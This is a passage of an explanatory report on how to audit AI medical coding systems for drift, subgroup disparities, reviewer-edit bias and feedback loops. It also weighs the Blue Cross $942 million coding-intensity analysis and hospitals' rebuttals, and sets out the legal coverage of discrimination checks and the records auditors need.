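The codes and payment groups change too. CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* sets out the payment groups for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, replacing the *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v43.1 Definitions Manual*. After such a revision, a missing code that made no difference to last year's bill may lower this year's. New diagnosis codes can also cause errors, because a classifier like PLM-ICD can assign only the codes it learned in training. It misses a new code in every patient until the developer retrains it. If the new code were for a complication of sickle cell disease, which in the United States mostly affects Black people, the false negative rate for Black patients would rise even though the model had not changed.

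The auditor can rerun a fixed set of notes every month to tell a change in the model from a change in the patients. If the codes for those notes change more than they normally do between repeated runs, someone has changed the model or its instructions. If they stay the same while results on live notes get worse, the cause is in the patients, the notes or the human reviewers.

Small groups are hard to monitor because their error rates are estimated from few codes. Suppose a model's false negative rate is 30% in every group, and each month experts code a random sample of notes that yields 200 reference codes from a large group and 20 from a small one. Under a common rule, an alarm is raised when a rate moves more than three standard errors from its usual level. The rate would have to exceed about 40% in the large group to trigger an alarm, but about 61% in the small group, where it could therefore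 double undetected. Pooling ten months of data would narrow the small group's limits, but a failure could then go unnoticed for most of a year. Sampling more notes from the small group each month would narrow the limits sooner.

Some warning signs, such as the number of codes per note or the average score, need no expert coding. They are available the same day, though a flu season will also change them.

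### Automating only the confident cases

A hospital can let the model code the notes it is confident about and send the rest to human coders. Suppose two patient groups, A and B, have 1,000 notes each, and the model is confident enough to code 60% of group A's notes but only 30% of group B's. Each note sent to a human coder waits four days and takes 30 minutes to code.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
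| Notes coded automatically | 600 | 300 |
| Notes sent to a human coder | 400 | 700 |
| Recall on automated notes | 95% | 95% |
| Average wait | 1.6 days | 2.8 days |
| Coders' time | 200 hours | 350 hours |

An audit of the automatically coded notes would find no disparity. But a clinic that mainly treats group B waits longer for payment and spends more on coders' time, and a screening programme that selects patients by code identifies those patients later.

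Whether group B also ends up with worse codes depends on the human coders' recall. Suppose notes in both groups have similar numbers of codes. If the human coders' recall is 85%, overall recall is 91% in group A and 88% in group B. If the human coders' recall is 99%, group B does slightly better (98% against 97%) because human coders handle more of its notes.

The pass rates can differ even when the model handles each code equally well in both groups. Suppose a note passes only if every code meets a confidence threshold, and each code independently has a 90% chance of meeting it. A note with five codes then has a 59% chance of passing and a note with 11 codes has a 31% chance, so patients with many conditions would wait longest. The hospital could ask coders to check only the doubtful codes on a long list, which would save time but make omissions harder to spot.

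No published study appears to compare pass rates or waiting times across patient groups for an automated medical coder. An auditor can calculate both from a hospital's logs. Measuring accuracy takes more work. Nobody corrects the notes that skip review, so experts have to code a random sample of them from scratch.

### What reviewers' edits show

On the remaining notes, a reviewer may see the codes the model suggests and accept or correct them. Gale, an editor at the trade publication HealthLeaders, advises hospitals to review these codes as rigorously as manual ones. How often reviewers edit the suggestions is easy to measure, but it is a poor substitute for the model's error rate.

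Suppose the model makes 100 mistakes on each group's notes, and reviewers correct 80 in group A but only 40 in group B, where the notes are longer. An auditor counting the corrections in the log would conclude that the model makes half as many mistakes in group B, but 60 mistakes remain in group B's final codes, compared with 20 in group A's.

Reviewers are especially likely to miss omissions, because finding a missing code takes more work than checking a suggested one. Auditors can measure this by planting known errors, including missing codes, in the coding of a set of practice notes and counting how many the reviewers fix in each patient group.

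### When accepted codes become training labels

If the developer retrains the model on the codes that reviewers accepted, uneven review turns into an uneven model. Let m_t be the share of patients with a condition whom the model finds after t rounds of retraining. Reviewers recover a share c of those it misses, and the retrained model reproduces a share k of the accepted codes:

m_{t+1} = k × [m_t + c × (1 − m_t)]

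Suppose the model initially finds 80% of patients in each group and k is 95%. Reviewers recover half of the missed cases in group A but only a tenth in group B. The "measured" recall below is calculated as if the accepted codes were correct.

| Rounds of retraining | Group A, true recall | Group A, measured | Group B, true recall | Group B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 89% | 80% | 98% |
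| 1 | 86% | 92% | 78% | 97% |
| 5 | 90% | 95% | 72% | 96% |
| Long run | 90% | 95% | 66% | 95% |

Group B never looks worse than group A, even as the true gap grows to about 25 points. The example assumes the developer discards older labels each time. Keeping the original human codes in the training data would slow the decline.

Using insurers' acceptance of claims as the label would be worse. Some vendors advertise that insurers accept more than 98% of their claims without correction, but the law firm McGuireWoods warns that this does not show the claims were properly coded. An insurer has little reason to question a claim that leaves out diabetes. If nobody recovers the missed cases, c is zero, and the model in the example would find only 62% of patients after five rounds.

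The hospital should therefore record which codes a person assigned without seeing a suggestion, and the auditor should score the model against those.

### Claims data and the Blue Cross analysis

Insurers and government agencies can audit coding without access to the model or the clinical notes, because their claims data list the diagnoses, procedures and payments for millions of stays. If a diagnosis becomes much more common but its treatment does not, the cause may be a change in coding rather than in patients' health. Missing codes are harder to detect, but a patient who fills insulin prescriptions and has no diabetes code is an obvious case to check.

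The largest recent example comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a US federation of health insurers, which estimated in September 2026 that more complex coding had added $942 million to its members' costs. The estimate covers only inpatient care and is the total for 2024 and 2025 compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). About 70% of it ($653 million) came from secondary diagnoses. Among patients having major bowel surgery, for example, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Anaemia diagnoses also rose, without a rise in transfusions.

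The association attributes part of the increase to AI because the increase coincided with the spread of AI coding tools to more than 60% of hospital systems. It argues that patients who were actually sicker would have received more treatment. But Luke Chalker, who leads its data science, also said that several factors contribute, according to a news blog's account of the release and the reaction to it (Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA*, 2026). The release names no hospitals or vendors and does not establish that any particular diagnosis was wrong.

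The September analysis builds on a study from March, whose method Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, set out in more detail. They took claims from April 2022 to March 2025 and kept the types of stay that have more than one severity level. A stay counted as complex if a complication or comorbidity had raised its level. They then compared actual costs with what the later stays would have cost if the share of complex ones had not changed. In its simplest form:

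added cost = number of stays × rise in the complex share × extra cost of a complex stay

If the complex share of 1,000 stays rises from 50% to 55%, and a complex stay costs $5,000 more, the added cost is $250,000. This formula removes the effect of price rises but not that of sicker patients, because it counts every shift towards complex stays in the same way.

In the tenth of hospitals where the complex share grew fastest, it rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest. These hospitals were selected for their growth, so the contrast alone is weak evidence of a change in coding practice. They also started with a lower complex share than the others, which is consistent with earlier under-coding.

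The results for anaemia after childbirth are more specific. All figures are percentages of maternity stays:

| Hospitals | Anaemia code, 2022 | Anaemia code, 2025 | Transfusion, 2022 | Transfusion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia codes grew by more than 30% | 4.0 | 12.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| All others | 7.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Catching up with the other hospitals would account for about half of the 8.3-point rise. The other half needs a different explanation, unless the other hospitals were under-coding as well. Transfusion rates rose by half in the first group, although Wennberg and colleagues describe them as flat. Anaemia codes still outpaced them, roughly tripling.

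The strongest evidence of over-coding is a chart audit by one Blue Cross insurer. At one hospital system, the share of maternity stays with the anaemia code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years, and fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria. The insurer picked this system because it was an extreme case, and the study does not give the number of charts audited, so the result cannot be applied to hospitals in general. The audit also does not show that software suggested the codes, and Wennberg and colleagues inferred the role of AI from timing, surveys and company announcements.

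### The replies from hospitals and billing companies

The American Hospital Association rejected the September analysis as lacking context. It had already argued in its August *Fact Sheet* (2026) that patients were older and sicker, that simpler cases had moved to outpatient care, and that coding guidelines had changed.

The move to outpatient care could greatly increase the share of hospital stays that are complex. Suppose a hospital has 500 complex and 500 simple stays, and 100 of the simple ones move to a clinic. The complex share rises from 50% to 56% with no change in coding or in anyone's health. Auditors can test this explanation by counting complex stays per 1,000 insured people, which should not rise if simple cases are merely leaving. The move to outpatient care is a poor explanation for a rise in recorded anaemia after childbirth, since most US births still take place in hospital.

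The rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, cited in the fact sheet, does not by itself show that patients became sicker. The index is an average of payment weights, which depend on the codes assigned, so more thorough coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that billing companies argue their tools correct years of under-documentation. Human coders did miss many diagnoses. At UCLA in 2019, for example, they left out low blood sodium in most of the stays where test results showed it.

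In RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a reply to the March study, the documentation specialist Cheryl Ericson also questions the use of transfusions to judge whether an anaemia code is legitimate. The official guidelines allow a secondary diagnosis if it required evaluation, monitoring, tests, treatment or a longer stay. Doctors first treat heavy bleeding after birth with fluids and drugs that contract the womb, so a woman can have a legitimate anaemia code without a transfusion. Ericson accepts that some hospitals over-report anaemia.

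Both explanations can be partly true. Christopher Whaley, a health economist quoted by Bot Mutiny, says that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate and had gone unrecorded, while others raise the payment without affecting the patient's care. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), even Razia Hashmi, the Blue Cross association's vice president of clinical affairs, accepts that some of the coding may be correct. Hashmi thinks upcoding is more likely, because similar hospitals with similar patients have diverged. The $942 million is therefore best read as an estimate of what the shift towards complex stays cost insurers. It is still unclear how much of that cost paid for false or trivial diagnoses, and how much of it AI caused.

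### Data that could settle the dispute

Laboratory results would help most in telling whether an AI coder is recording conditions that were previously missed or adding codes that patients' results don't support. Suppose blood tests show that 80 of every 1,000 women giving birth at a hospital meet the criteria for anaemia, both before and after the hospital installs the coder, and that 40 were coded as anaemic before. If 75 are now coded as anaemic, and all of them are among the 80, the hospital is recording cases it used to miss. If 123 are, at least 43 of them do not meet the criteria. Blinded reviewers could then check a sample of charts from both periods to see whether doctors had documented and managed the condition. The sample should include women without the code.

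Showing that AI caused the change takes the date on which each hospital switched its tool on. Researchers could then subtract the change at hospitals without the tool from the change at hospitals with it:

effect = (after − before, with AI) − (after − before, without AI)

This subtraction gives 8.0 points for the anaemia table, but that is not an estimate of AI's effect, because the study grouped those hospitals by how much their codes grew. Logs that record whether a person or a model first proposed each code would be more direct evidence.

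Neither Blue Cross analysis appears to have a published breakdown by patient group. Wennberg and colleagues divided their results by hospital, and their maternity figures cover only patients who gave birth. The analyses therefore can't show whether codes were added more often for Black or Hispanic patients, or whether AI tools recovered missed diagnoses more often for some groups than others. The claims also come from commercial insurance, so they leave out people whose main coverage is Medicaid or Medicare.

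Outside auditors have their own interests. An insurer that pays the bill has good reason to look for over-coding but little reason to look for omissions. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, have the opposite incentive because they earn more for sicker members. *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes*, by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined diagnoses that a Blue Cross insurer submitted under that programme.

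### Who has to check for discrimination

US law prohibits discrimination in federally funded health programmes, but it does not explicitly require hospitals to test a coder used only for billing. The ban, in Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability. The federal health department's rule for applying it, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), took effect in July 2024 and has a section on "patient care decision support tools", meaning tools, automated or not, that support clinical decisions.

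Organisations covered by the rule must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring any protected attribute, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. Both duties were still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) on 8 February 2026.

Automated medical coding generally falls outside the Section 1557 rule on patient care decision support tools. According to the National Law Review, the rule does not apply to coding that is unrelated to clinical decisions affecting patient care. *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, a guide from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, also lists coding, scheduling and staffing as excluded uses.

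Whether the section covers a coder depends on how its codes are used. A coder that only prepares bills is probably outside the section. If the same codes also update a patient's problem list or select patients for screening, a hospital would have a harder time arguing that they are unrelated to care. AHIMA, the professional association for medical coders, says the section covers software that decides whether treatment is medically necessary. That software may rely on codes from an excluded coder, so checking the software alone could miss mistakes that come from those codes.

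Discriminatory coding may still be prohibited despite the exclusion, because Section 1557's general ban is broader than the section on decision tools. But the ban is hard to enforce when nobody has to test for violations. Hospitals face stronger pressure to look for over-coding, since false claims to federal programmes can bring heavy penalties. A hospital that checks only for legal risk could therefore miss omitted codes and disparities between patient groups.

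### Records the auditor needs

A hospital should start keeping the following records on the first day of use:

| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The score of every code, including rejected ones, and the thresholds | Separate poor scoring from a badly chosen threshold |
| Whether each note passed the confidence cut, with times | Compare automation and delay between groups |
| Versions of the model, its instructions, the ICD and the payment groups | Match a change in errors to a change in the system |
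| The model's suggestions before review, and each reviewer's edits | Separate the model's mistakes from the reviewers' |
| Age, sex, ethnicity, insurance and language, with the date of entry | Calculate error rates by subgroup |
| Site, ward and note template | Look for failing groups outside the demographic table |
| The submitted codes and the insurer's decision | Trace mistakes to bills and refused claims |

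The date a patient's race was entered matters because staff often record it only after several visits, as Gosciak and colleagues found. If a generative coder doesn't produce scores, the hospital can save its candidate codes and rerun a sample of notes to see how often the output changes.

The vendor may hold many of these records, so the hospital has to secure access to them in the contract. It should also check that the software keeps the model's original suggestion when a reviewer saves a correction. If the correction overwrites the suggestion, auditors cannot tell later which mistakes the model made.
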